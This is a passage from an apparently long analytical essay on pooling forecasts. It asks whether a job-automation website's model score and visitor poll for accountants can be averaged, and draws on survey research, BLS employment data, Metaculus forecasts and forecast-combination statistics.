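A poll that misrepresents public opinion can still be a good forecast. Meng's formula measures how far the voters' average opinion is from the population's, but a forecaster wants to know what will happen to accountants, and the average American may have no idea. Suppose the right answer is 70%, the public's average is 50% and the voters' average is 66%. The poll would be off by 16 points as a measure of public opinion, but by only 4 as a forecast. A self-selected crowd could even forecast better than a random one if people who know about accounting or AI are more likely to vote.

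Unrepresentative samples have produced good forecasts. For *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and colleagues polled people through Microsoft's Xbox games console for the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. About 345,000 people took part, of whom 93% were men and about two-thirds were under 30. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election. After the researchers adjusted the answers, their estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts, who relied on conventional surveys.

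The adjustment, called multilevel regression and poststratification, has three steps:

1. The researchers asked each participant for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which divided the electorate into more than 170,000 groups.
2. They estimated support for each candidate in every group. Most groups had few participants or none, so the model borrowed information from similar groups. An older woman in Ohio, for instance, is partly like other older women and partly like other people in Ohio.
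3. They averaged the groups' estimates, weighting each group by its share of the electorate according to exit polls from 2008.

The accountant poll has none of the data needed for weighting. The site asks for a single click and does not ask voters where they live, how old they are or whether they work in accounting. There is also no target population to weight them to.

This information would change which figure a researcher reports. Suppose 20% of the votes come from accountants, who average 30%, and 80% come from other people, who average 75%. The poll would show 66%, its real figure for June 2026. A researcher who wanted accountants' opinion would report 30%. One who wanted American workers' opinion would report about 75%, because accountants make up only about 0.9% of the US workforce. The published 66% would apply only to the mix of people who happened to visit.

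Adjusting the Xbox data also worked because voters decide elections, so a more accurate picture of the electorate gives a better forecast. Public opinion about accounting, however, has little influence on how many accountants firms will employ in 2046. Perfect demographic weights would make the poll a good survey of public opinion, but someone would still have to find out whether the public predicts employment well. The Xbox example therefore supports the claim that a skewed sample can be repaired, but only weakly supports using this poll as a forecast.

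### Your job and other people's jobs

Surveys with proper samples suggest that people consistently worry more about automation's effect on work in general than on their own jobs. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, two-thirds of Americans expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work humans do now. Yet 80% expected their own job or profession to remain largely unchanged over the same period, and only 11% of workers were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job to automation.

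Pew found a milder version of the same pattern after ChatGPT appeared. In results published in April 2025, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In a survey published that February, 32% of workers expected AI to mean fewer opportunities for them personally. The questions differed, so the gap is only a rough measure.

AlbanyCEO's *One in Four US Workers Say Technology Will Eliminate Job* (2017) reports a 2017 poll of more than 1,100 US workers that used the same 20-year horizon as the website. Of those asked, 26% thought it very or somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within 20 years, and 45% thought it not at all likely. The pollsters also asked a randomly chosen half of the sample about the next five years, and 13% of that half thought it likely. The share only doubled when the period was four times as long, which suggests that people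 do not think very precisely about the time limit.

These surveys can't show whether people are too calm about their own jobs or too alarmed about everyone else's. Workers know about parts of their job that outsiders overlook. A commenter on the Swedish version of the accountant page at Will Robots Take My Job? asked others to "stop making it obvious you don't work in accounting". But workers also have reasons to believe that their training will keep its value. On the English page, *Accountants and Auditors*, a former machine-learning developer argued that AI specialists are better judges of how easy a job is to automate than the people doing it.

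Judging by the BLS review of supposedly threatened jobs, the calmer view would have been more accurate in the 2010s, but a calm crowd could still be wrong in 2035.

Insiders and outsiders judge an occupation's risk differently, so the website's polled risk depends on the share of voters who work in the occupation. Accountants defending their profession would lower the figure for accounting, and curious outsiders would raise it. The same percentage on two occupations' pages could reflect quite different views if one page attracts mostly insiders.

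News probably moves the figure too, although the site's data are not enough to tell by how much. If the site weights all votes equally, the accountant poll's rise from 60% to 65% during 2025 means the newer votes were much more pessimistic than the older ones. They would have averaged 80% if a quarter of all votes were new. People may have changed their minds as AI improved, or a more worried group may have started visiting. In October 2025 a commenter on the programmers' page cited layoffs at large companies, job cuts at Salesforce and OpenAI's hiring of former bankers to support a pessimistic view. Layoffs make headlines more often than firms keeping their accountants, so even accurate news would tend to push votes up.

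A poll that keeps its old votes also changes slowly. Between early 2026 and June 2026, the accountant page gained 105 votes. Even if all of them had been "Highly likely", the mean would have risen by only about half a point. The displayed rise from 65% to 66% was therefore mostly or entirely rounding, and the figure still includes opinions from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

### Votes without consequences

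Voters on the site have little reason to be accurate. They get no score and no reward, and nobody will tell them in 2046 whether they were right. Even voters who want to get better at forecasting can't, because they won't find out about their mistakes.

Voters may have a motive to exaggerate. Will Robots Take My Job encourages visitors to vote by telling them that "your vote influences the perceived risk for your occupation". An accountant worried about recruitment might vote "No chance" to avoid scaring off students, and one who wants less competition might do the opposite. If their forecasts were graded by the Brier score, both would expect a worse result for misstating their beliefs. The website counts a joke or protest vote as much as one from an auditor who has thought about the question for years.

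These problems come from how the site runs its poll. Lay people can do better when asked for more, as in a 2026 survey that collected dated forecasts from both the public and experts. For a useful poll on accountants, the site would ask for a percentage instead of a label, record whether each voter works in the field, and include a question that can be settled within a year or two, such as whether the official count of accountants will fall. Answers to the short-term question would give each voter a track record, which the site could use to decide how much weight to give their 20-year answer.

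## Getting both numbers to answer the same question

Pooling makes sense only when both sources estimate the probability of the same event, and the website's two risks for accountants differ in almost everything that defines an event. Asking voters a dated question with a clear test would fix only the voters' number.

| | Calculated risk (39%) | Polled risk (66%) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Machines take over the whole role | Robots or AI "replace" accountants, with no definition |
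| Date | None | 20 years after each vote, so 2039 for the oldest votes and 2046 for the newest |
| Scale | Resemblance to occupations that the operator labelled replaceable | Mean of five verbal answers, converted to percentages |
| What would count as being wrong | Nothing, since the operator offers it only as a comparison tool | Nothing that voters agreed on in advance |

The missing date matters even if "replaced" means the same thing in both columns. The chance that machines ever replace accountants must be at least as high as the chance that they do so by 2046. If the model's 39% is a probability with no deadline, its 20-year equivalent is 39% or less, and an equal-weight average with the poll could be at most 52.5%. The operator has not said how long replacement might take, so we can't tell how much lower either figure should be.

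Averaging the probabilities of different events also hides whether the sources disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that accounting jobs will fall by a tenth by 2030, and another gives a 10% chance that they will fall by half by 2046. The two might agree on the probability of each event, but their average, 20%, is not the probability of either.

### Averaging ranks instead of percentages

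A defender of the site could reply that both numbers are rough signals of the same underlying risk. Averaging a temperature of 39 degrees with a pain rating of 7 would be meaningless, but a doctor could sensibly use both to decide which patient to see first. The same reasoning can justify averaging the two sources' ranks, because a rank depends only on how a source orders the occupations, not on its scale.

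Averaging the raw numbers and averaging their percentile ranks can give opposite answers. Suppose the model's scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the polled risks from 40% to 70%. Occupation A has a score of 80% and a polled risk of 42%, while occupation B has 50% and 68%. The plain average makes A look slightly riskier, at 61% to B's 59%. But A is at the 80th percentile of the scores and the 7th of the poll, which average about 43, while B is at the 50th and 93rd, which average about 72. The plain average favours A only because the model's scores are more spread out than the polled risks.

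The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used ranks for this reason in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, which combines five outside measures of exposure. Three are theoretical measures that rate what AI could do, and two are usage measures that draw on people's conversations with Claude and Copilot. BLS gave every occupation a percentile rank on each measure, meaning the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took each occupation's median rank across the three theoretical measures and, separately, across the two usage measures. A clustering algorithm sorted the occupations into four categories from "low" to "very high".

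BLS warns that these categories do not forecast employment or estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers. This is because the categories are based on ranks, and a rank can put accountants above 80% of other occupations without showing whether 5% or 60% of occupations will shrink.

Combining ranks also requires both sources to order occupations by the same thing. The LMI Institute, a US organisation that works on labour market information, rates exposure to automation from 1 to 10. Its most exposed occupations include subway operators, roof bolters in mines and mail carriers, but a chatbot can do very little of their work. Averaging that ranking with one of exposure to language models would mix two different risks.

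### A question with a checkable answer

Anyone who wants a percentage chance has to choose an event first. The most convenient source for defining one is the BLS's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, which counts employees in about 830 occupations. A suitable question would be "Will the May 2030 OEWS estimate for accountants and auditors, code 13-2011, be at least 10% lower than the May 2025 estimate?" If the 2025 estimate were the same as 2024's 1,448,290, the answer would be yes for a 2030 estimate of about 1,303,000 or lower.

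Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* and the survey's history show what the wording has to allow for:

- OEWS leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms. An accountant who sets up alone disappears from the count while still doing the same work.
- Each estimate combines six half-yearly rounds of the survey, so it reacts slowly. If firms suddenly cut 15% of their accountants in mid-2029, only the last two rounds would record it, and the 2030 estimate would fall by only about 5%. BLS says this method makes the data less useful for tracking changes over time.
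- Occupation codes change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021) describes moving to a new set of codes between May 2010 and May 2012, with estimates in the meantime based on a mixture of old and new. A question should say which codes apply and require a crosswalk, a table that matches one set to the other.
- BLS usually publishes in late March or early April of the following year, so forecasters would have to wait until 2031 for the answer.

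Neither of the site's numbers described this event. Employment could fall by 10% because firms move the work abroad, or stay level while software does half the work. But in 2031 everyone could agree on what had happened. The site would have to ask its visitors the new question, because their old votes can't be converted into answers to it. It can convert the score if there is data on what happened to occupations with similar scores.

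### Turning a score into a probability

The usual tool is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from one or more inputs. With the score as the only input, the formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta s)}}$$

Here *s* is an occupation's score, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability that its employment falls by at least 10% over five years. The formula has the same shape as Frey and Osborne's, but they fitted theirs to the researchers' labels, and this one uses what happened to jobs. The fitting chooses the values of α and β that make the actual outcomes most probable, by maximising

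$$\sum_i \left[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

where *o* is 1 for each occupation that shrank by 10% or more and 0 for every other occupation.

The constant α moves every probability up or down together, and β sets how much the score matters. If β is 0, the score contains no useful information and every occupation gets the base rate. Suppose that the fitting gave α = −2 and β = 1, which are made-up values:

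| Score | Probability of a fall of at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 39% | 17% |
| 69% | 21% |
| 94% | 26% |
| 100% | 27% |

With these values, a score of 94% means a one-in-four chance, and the gap between scores of 94% and 39% shrinks from 55 percentage points to nine. Each version of the site's model would need its own α and β, since the same score means something different in each.

Past evidence suggests that β would be small. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman and Ganguli, 2020) found that, in US jobs between 2005 and 2015, an occupation's degree of automation and the repetitiveness of its tasks were only weakly related to later changes in its employment. Most of the change in what people did at work happened within occupations, so accountants, for example, could do different work without their number falling.

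To fit the formula, an analyst needs each occupation's score at the start of a period and its employment at the start and end, under the same codes. OEWS has used the government's standard occupation codes since 1999, so its data cover five separate five-year periods up to 2024. Each period has about 800 occupations, but for judging how often occupations shrink in a typical period, the analyst has closer to five cases than 4,000, because one recession can reduce employment in hundreds of occupations at once. Sampling error alone can also move the employment estimates for small occupations by 10%.

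The exposure score must also be one that somebody could have calculated at the start of the period. Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities meet this requirement for any period starting after their study. The site's current model does not meet it for past periods, because its operator chose the "clearly replaceable" occupations recently, perhaps after seeing some of them shrink. The model could therefore seem to predict declines that the operator already knew about. The analyst should then fit the formula on earlier periods and test it on a later one. If the formula's Brier score is no better than the score from giving every occupation the base rate, the exposure score does not improve the forecast.

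Even a formula that passes may fail in the future. In the student paper *A Statistical Investigation on Workforce Automation*, Jacobson fitted a logistic regression to Frey and Osborne's 70 labels and compared the results with job growth. Occupations with higher predicted probabilities of automation grew more slowly from 2010 to 2019, but there was no statistically significant link in 2008–2009 or 2019–2020. Both of those periods included a recession, so the relationship is a poor guide to a five-year period that may include one.

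Generative AI could also change the direction of the relationship. Gad Levanon, a labour market researcher, tested two widely used exposure indexes against OEWS data for 2025. One had a correlation of +0.28 with employment growth, so the jobs it rated as more exposed tended to grow faster. A β fitted to those data would probably be negative, so a higher score would lower the forecast risk. That might be correct while AI mostly helps professionals do more, but it could be badly wrong once AI can do most of their work.

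The scores also go out of date. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) therefore re-rates each occupation at every stage of the technology, from chatbots to reasoning models and agents. It found that young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations, with the largest declines in the most recent periods, while total employment stayed flat. In an older fit, α deserves more trust than β. When the technology has changed, moving β towards zero and refitting α is a reasonable precaution because it brings each occupation's forecast closer to the base rate.

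### How Metaculus asks about jobs

Metaculus, a website where anyone can sign up and make forecasts, has asked questions of this kind since April 2026. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* covers total US employment and 15 occupational groups. Metaculus uses OEWS data to settle the questions about occupations. If the occupation codes change, it will use crosswalks to map the new figures back to the 2025 codes.

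Forecasters enter a range of outcomes with probabilities, not just a single number. Metaculus combines them into a recency-weighted median, which Metaculus' *FAQ* explains. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to

$$w(n) = e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 36 forecasters, the six newest forecasts have about 47% of the weight. One extreme forecast hardly changes the median, however far it is from the others.

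Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster confirms or updates it. Votes on Will Robots Take My Job do not expire. Metaculus hides the combined forecast when a question opens, so that early forecasts do not influence later ones. It scores every forecaster when the question resolves, which gives them a reason to be careful.

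The dashboard for Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) shows these median forecasts for total US employment, compared with 2025, as of 5 December 2026:

| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| If real GDP growth is positive | not asked | −0.4% | −1.2% |
| If AI benchmark progress stagnates | not asked | +0.9% | +0.7% |

The Hub's front page gives undated figures of +1%, −0.5% and −4% for the first row. The dashboard is the safer source because it includes the date Metaculus collected the data. Both show a modest decline after 2027, and the uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two sources. For 2035, the middle half of the combined forecast runs from −11.3% to +4.5%.

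No question covers accountants alone, and the nearest group is financial specialists, the official category that includes them. The median forecast for that group is −3.3% for 2030 and −9.7% for 2035. The 2030 forecast gives a 25% chance of a fall of more than 14.3% and a 50% chance of a fall of more than 3.3%, so the chance of a fall of at least 10% must lie between 25% and 50%, probably around a third. Unlike either of the site's numbers, this is a forecast of an event that can be checked, although accountants may do better or worse than the rest of the group.

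These medians can move a lot. In June 2026 the Metaculus dashboard showed a median of −2.8% for financial specialists in 2035, from 28 forecasters. By December there were 48 forecasters and the median had fallen by about seven percentage points. Some of that drop may be due to news about AI, and some to new people joining.

The forecasts and exposure scores agree on software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives, the three groups with the largest expected falls. They differ on teachers, whom researchers rate as highly exposed. Forecasters expect schools and parents to want a person in the classroom even if AI does more of the teaching, and the median forecast for school teachers in 2035 is only −3.3%. Warehouse workers get low exposure scores because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to replace more of them by 2035. The nearest group, labourers and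 movers, has a median forecast of −6.5%.

Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* attributes these gaps to people's judgements about classroom norms and the spread of robots, which a score cannot capture. People can add such judgements to a model, but we don't yet know whether they are right about teachers, because none of the employment questions has resolved.

### Deciding whether AI was the cause

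The main employment questions don't mention AI, and Metaculus accepts that other causes could contribute to the changes. It argues that AI is the main cause partly by comparison with official projections, which show employment growing by about 3% over the next decade. Metaculus treats that growth as what would happen with little or no AI. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) describes how BLS builds expected AI effects into its projections, so the gap between +3% and −2.2% doesn't isolate AI's effect.

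The conditional questions work better. The 2035 median is 2.9 points higher if AI progress stagnates, which suggests that forecasters attribute most of the expected decline to future AI progress. This gap may misstate AI's effect for two reasons. Metaculus annuls a conditional question if its condition does not come true, so forecasters who expect AI to keep improving have little reason to spend time on the stagnation question. A world in which AI stalls could also differ in other ways, for example if a collapse in AI investment caused a recession. Forecasters who allow for that will give a lower forecast for the stagnation question, which makes AI's effect look smaller.

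The GDP question assumes economic growth, so it also leaves out recessions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do the same with AI, the question would miss many of the cuts.

Past data are no easier to interpret. Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that exposed jobs were already doing worse before the chatbot appeared, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. Exposure scores also reflect other kinds of technology. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a survey of 5,762 workers found that those in more exposed jobs were more likely to report using AI, but controlling for their use of three other workplace technologies cut that relationship by about a third.

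A question about jobs lost to AI would need someone to decide why each job was lost, and people would argue about the answer just as they could argue about "replaced". A question about the total number of accountants avoids this, but the total also reflects every other cause. The total probably matters more to a student deciding whether to train as an accountant.

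## When a simple average is defensible

Suppose Will Robots Take My Job used both its exposure score and its visitor poll to estimate the probability that the official count of accountants will fall by at least 10% by 2030. A fitted formula would convert the score into a probability, and the poll would ask visitors for theirs. The two numbers would probably still differ, and someone would have to decide whether to average them.

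### What averaging guarantees

Write *g* for the model's probability, *f* for the poll's, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The squared error of the average is

$$\left(\frac{g+f}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(g-y)^2+(f-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(g-f)^2}{4}$$

We can check this by calling the two errors *a* = *g* − *y* and *b* = *f* − *y*. The left side is (*a* + *b*)²/4. The right side is (*a*² + *b*²)/2 − (*a* − *b*)²/4, which also simplifies to (*a* + *b*)²/4.

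The last term subtracts a square, so the average's squared error is never larger than the mean of the two sources' squared errors. This holds for every question, so it also holds for the Brier score, which is the mean squared error over all questions. The average's Brier score is strictly lower than the mean of the sources' scores unless they agree on every question.

For an example, treat the June 2026 figures of 39% and 66% as probabilities of one event. Their average is 52.5%.

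| Outcome | Model (39%) | Poll (66%) | Mean of the two scores | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.372 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.226 |
| Event does not happen | 0.152 | 0.436 | 0.294 | 0.276 |

The average gains 0.018 either way, a quarter of 0.27². But in each row one source does much better than the average. Averaging is only guaranteed to beat choosing a source at random.

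Over many questions, averaging a good source with a poor one can give much worse forecasts than using the good source alone. By the formula, the average beats the better source only if the mean squared gap between their forecasts is more than twice the difference in their Brier scores. If the scores were 0.10 and 0.30, the forecasts would have to differ by more than about 63 percentage points on a typical question. If they typically differed by 40 points, the average would score 0.16, much worse than the better source's 0.10.

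### Errors on opposite sides of the truth

Averaging helps most when one source is too high and the other too low. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll named this "bracketing" in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006). Suppose there turn out to be 1.30 million accountants in 2030, and two people had predicted 1.20 million and 1.36 million. They missed by 100,000 and 60,000, but the average of their forecasts, 1.28 million, missed by only 20,000. If they had predicted 1.36 million and 1.44 million, they would have missed by 60,000 and 140,000, and the average forecast would have missed by 100,000, the same as the average of their two misses.

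In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many people wrongly thought that the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than one typical person's estimate. So website visitors may undervalue an average as well as overvalue it.

Two probabilities for a yes-or-no event can bracket its true chance, *q*, but not its outcome, which is either 0 or 1 and so always lies on the same side of both. Forecasting *q* itself gives the best expected Brier score, so the aim is to get as close to *q* as possible.

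On a single question, a simple average is more accurate than the better source only when the true value, *q*, lies between the two sources and the worse source is less than three times as far from *q* as the better one. With the model at 39% and the poll at 66%, *q* must be between 45.75% and 59.25%, the middle half of the gap. If *q* is 42%, it still lies between the sources, but the model misses by 3 points, the average by 10.5 and the poll by 24.

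Nobody can observe *q* for one event, so nobody can tell whether a particular pair of forecasts brackets it, but some pairs are more likely to do so than others. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports Soll's view that people need different perspectives, information and training to bracket the truth. A classifier trained on O\*NET ratings and a crowd of website visitors are different, but the visitors can see the classifier's score before they vote, and the operator checks the classifier against the votes, which makes their errors more alike. Both could also be wrong for the same reason. If AI improves faster than both the operator and the visitors expect, both forecasts will be too low and averaging them will not help.

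### How much worse can the poll be?

The next step is to work out how inaccurate the poll can be before averaging it with the model does harm. Instead of fixing the weights at one half, give the poll a weight *w*, so that the pooled forecast is *g* + *w*(*f* − *g*). The expected Brier score is then

$$E[(g-y)^2]+2w\,E[(f-g)(g-y)]+w^2\,E[(f-g)^2]$$

where *E* means the average over many questions. This is a U-shaped curve in *w*, and its lowest point is at

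$$w^*=-\frac{E[(f-g)(g-y)]}{E[(f-g)^2]}$$

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) use this formula in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* to decide when a second forecast can improve a first. The best weight on the poll is positive if the poll tends to be below the model when the model is too high, and above it when the model is too low. A large disagreement between the two is not enough to make the weight positive.

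At *w* = 0 the pool is just the model. The curve is symmetric around *w*\*, so the pool matches the model's score again at *w* = 2*w*\* and beats it at any weight in between. A half-and-half average therefore beats the model alone only if *w*\* is more than 1/4. By the same argument with the sources swapped, it beats the poll alone only if *w*\* is less than 3/4.

The condition becomes simpler if neither source is too high or too low overall and their errors are uncorrelated. Let σ<sub>g</sub>² and σ<sub>f</sub>² be the error variances of the model and the poll, meaning their average squared distances from the true chance. Then

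$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

A simple average of two unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors beats the stronger forecast alone when the weaker one's error variance is less than three times as large (σ<sub>f</sub>² < 3σ<sub>g</sub>²), meaning its typical error is less than about 1.73 times as large. If the model typically misses by 15 points, the poll can miss by up to about 26 before the average becomes worse than the model alone.

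In the table below, the model's typical error is always 15 points, while the assumptions about the poll vary. The errors are root mean squares, so large misses count for more.

| Poll's error | Error of the equal-weight average | Best weight on the poll | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 12.5 | 36% | 12.0 |
| 30 points | 16.8 | 20% | 13.4 |
| 20 points, with a correlation of 0.5 with the model's | 15.2 | 23% | 14.4 |
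| 20 points, plus a bias of 20 points upwards | 16.0 | 22% | 13.3 |

The average has a smaller error than the model's 15 points only in the top row, where its error is √(15² + 20²)/2 = 12.5. In the correlated case, its error is √(15² + 20² + 2 × 0.5 × 15 × 20)/2 = 15.2. In the last row, averaging halves the bias to 10 points, and the average's error is √(12.5² + 10²) = 16.0.

The more correlated the poll's and the model's errors are, the closer the two must be in accuracy for averaging to help. With a correlation of 0.5, the poll's error can be at most 1.30 times the model's, and with a correlation of 0.9, at most 1.05 times.

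Bias can make an average more or less accurate, depending on its direction. Suppose the poll is 20 points too high, as in the last row, and the model is 20 points too low, on top of its random error of 15 points. The biases cancel, and the average has an error of 12.5 points, compared with 25 for the model and 28.3 for the poll. The case for averaging the accountant figures would be strong if we knew that the site's visitors exaggerate and its model understates, but nobody has evidence of either.

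Even where the equal-weight average loses to the model, the poll should still get a weight of 20% or more. Similarly, Tiwari and colleagues found that language models forecast much worse than markets and crowds, but adding them with weights based on past results still slightly improved the market and crowd forecasts.

### The evidence for equal weights

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors. The combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

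Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and called their results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy. Simple averages did surprisingly well, and in many studies they performed best or almost best. In one forecasting competition that used 1,001 economic time series, the simple average of the forecasts outperformed the weighted average.

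The closest precedent for averaging a model with human opinion is *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager* (Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, 1990). In all five business forecasting situations it studied, combining a statistical model with a manager's judgement beat either one alone. But the managers were forecasting their own line of business, so their judgement was a much better input than a website poll open to anyone.

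Simple averages of forecasts keep beating sophisticated weights, even though the best possible weights can't be worse than equal ones. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), James Stock and Mark Watson named this puzzle in 2004. If the weaker of two sources deserves 20% of the weight, it seems odd that giving it 50% so often works better than using sophisticated weights.

### Why estimated weights often lose

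The most common explanation for why a simple average can beat a weighted one is that nobody knows the best weights. Researchers have to estimate them from past forecasts, and the estimates can be further off than equal weights.

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows how estimating the weight can add to a pool's error. When the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the error variance gains a term equal to the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two sources. An equal-weight average has no such term because its weight is fixed at one half.

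The expected Brier score of a pool with weight *w* is worse than that of the best pool by *E*[(*f* − *g*)²] × (*w* − *w*\*)². An estimated weight therefore beats equal weights only if it is typically closer to *w*\* than 0.5 is. In the top row of the last table, *w*\* is 0.36, so the estimate must typically be within 0.14 of it.

Claeskens and colleagues also ran a million simulations for each of a range of settings, estimating the weights from 30 past observations. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated "optimal" weights produced an error variance about 3% to 4% larger than equal weights did. When one forecast was far more accurate, the estimated weights produced an error variance up to about 15% smaller.

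A simpler method weights each source in proportion to one over its error variance and ignores correlation between the sources. It lost almost no accuracy when the sources were equally good, and gained nearly as much as the full method when they were not. Clemen reports that earlier studies with real data also found it was usually better to ignore correlations when calculating weights.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, points out that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if better weights would not improve much on a simple average. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) examined how large the gains could be, using predictions of US economic growth between 1968 and 2019 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists. The forecasters' errors were similar in size and positively correlated in every pair they examined.

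Elliott and Liao then formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same quarters. On data not used to estimate the weights, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups. In simulations with similar forecasters whose errors were positively correlated, equal weights usually lost less than 5% in accuracy, even compared with perfect weights. They conclude that weighting brings large gains only if some forecasters are much better than others or if their errors are negatively correlated.

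They also give a formula for the error added by estimating weights, which can be used to work out how much data a website would need. With two sources and *T* past questions, the added error is at best the error that remains with the best weights, including the unpredictable part, divided by *T*. For an event with a 30% chance, the unpredictable part of the Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is far larger than the differences between ways of pooling.

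If the model misses by 15 points and the poll by 20, the best weights improve the Brier score by only about 0.0012 compared with equal weights. Estimating the weights from *T* independent questions with known answers adds about 0.224/*T* to the expected score, so the site would need about 180 such questions before it could expect the estimated weights to outperform equal weights. If the poll missed by 30 points, about 23 questions would be enough. A site therefore needs much more data to improve on equal weights when its sources are similarly accurate than when one is much worse.

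*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation, based on the statistical tests researchers use to compare pools. Two pools that weight the same sources differently can differ a lot in quality, but random variation in the sources can hide that difference. On this view, some of the studies that found no benefit from weighting could not have detected one. The practical advice is the same for someone with few resolved questions, but the case for it is weaker because equal weights may be worse than the alternatives without anyone being able to show it.

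Weights can also go out of date. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists sudden changes in the process being forecast as another reason estimated weights perform badly. That could easily apply to AI, because a weight that suited exposure scores in the 2010s might be quite wrong once AI can do more of an accountant's work.

### Does this cover the accountant page?

The research only partly supports the site's average, even once both numbers refer to the same event. Most of the evidence for equal weights comes from combining sources of similar quality, such as professional economists or standard statistical models. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on its operator's labels and a self-selected poll to be equally good, and equal weights do badly when sources differ greatly in quality. But such different sources probably make less similar mistakes than two economists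 do, so the average can tolerate a larger difference in quality.

The estimation-error argument doesn't directly apply either. It is a reason to prefer equal weights to weights estimated from past results, and the site has no past results. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when nobody knows which source is better, but this is a much weaker justification than evidence that they have worked for these sources before.

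There is also some evidence that the two numbers would not be equally reliable. A formula fitted to past employment keeps its forecasts close to the base rate, but raw votes are not adjusted toward it. The made-up formula from the last section turned a score of 39% into a 17% chance that employment would fall by at least 10%. If visitors answered the new question with 66%, an equal-weight average would be 41.5%, which is 24.5 points above the model's forecast.

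That average would be closer to the truth than the model's estimate only if the true chance were above about 29%. This is possible, since Metaculus forecasters' estimates for financial specialists imply a chance of probably around a third. But averaging the two numbers assumes that accountants face a much higher risk than the past record of similarly scored jobs suggests, and anyone who does so should have a reason for that assumption.

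Averaging two poor sources can also be less accurate than using the base rate alone. If occupations' true chances of shrinking typically differ from the base rate by only 10 points, giving every occupation the base rate would have an error of 10 points, compared with 12.5 points in the best row of the earlier table. A site should therefore compare its average with the base rate as well as with the model and the poll.

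Counting the whole crowd as one voice is easier to defend. It may seem unfair that 7,029 voters have the same weight as one model, but extra votes do not remove the errors that voters share. Suppose that the voters' shared error is typically 20 points and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 35 points around the crowd's view. The poll's error with *n* votes is then

$$\sqrt{20^2+\frac{35^2}{n}}$$

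This gives a poll error of 26.6 points for four votes, 24.0 for seven, 20.1 for 502 and 20.0 for 7,029. The clerks' page, with 502 votes, would be almost as reliable as the accountants' page, with 7,029, so the site was right to ignore this difference in votes. But it should give less weight to a poll with only a few votes. If the model's error is 15 points, the average would be worse than the model alone for a poll with four votes and better for one with five or more.

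Research also finds that the first few forecasters in a group improve accuracy the most. Clemen cites a 1978 study in which most of the improvement came from combining the first two or three forecasters. In Duke Fuqua's article, Soll estimates that going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50.

Before combining forecasts, Clemen suggests checking whether the choice of forecast would change the decision. A student who would study accounting at either a 39% or a 66% risk doesn't need an average. For a student who would accept only the lower risk, the 52.5% average hides the disagreement that matters most and looks more certain than it is. The site would serve that student better by showing both forecasts next to the average.

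## Pooling in log-odds and making the result more extreme

Equally weighted forecasts can still be combined in several ways. *Will Robots Take My Job?* averaged percentages. Forecasters also use the median or average the log-odds, and the choice matters a great deal for some forecasts.

### Three ways to pool the same forecasts

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities, so the site's average was a linear pool with equal weights. The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted by size. With only two forecasts, it equals their simple average.

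A log-odds pool starts from the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 75%, for example, means odds of 3 to 1. The method averages the natural logarithms of the odds and turns the result back into a probability:

$$L=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The weights *w* add up to 1. Equal weights give the geometric mean of the odds. A 2% forecast means odds of 1 to 49, and a 50% forecast means 1 to 1, so their geometric mean is 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

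| Forecasts | Linear pool | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
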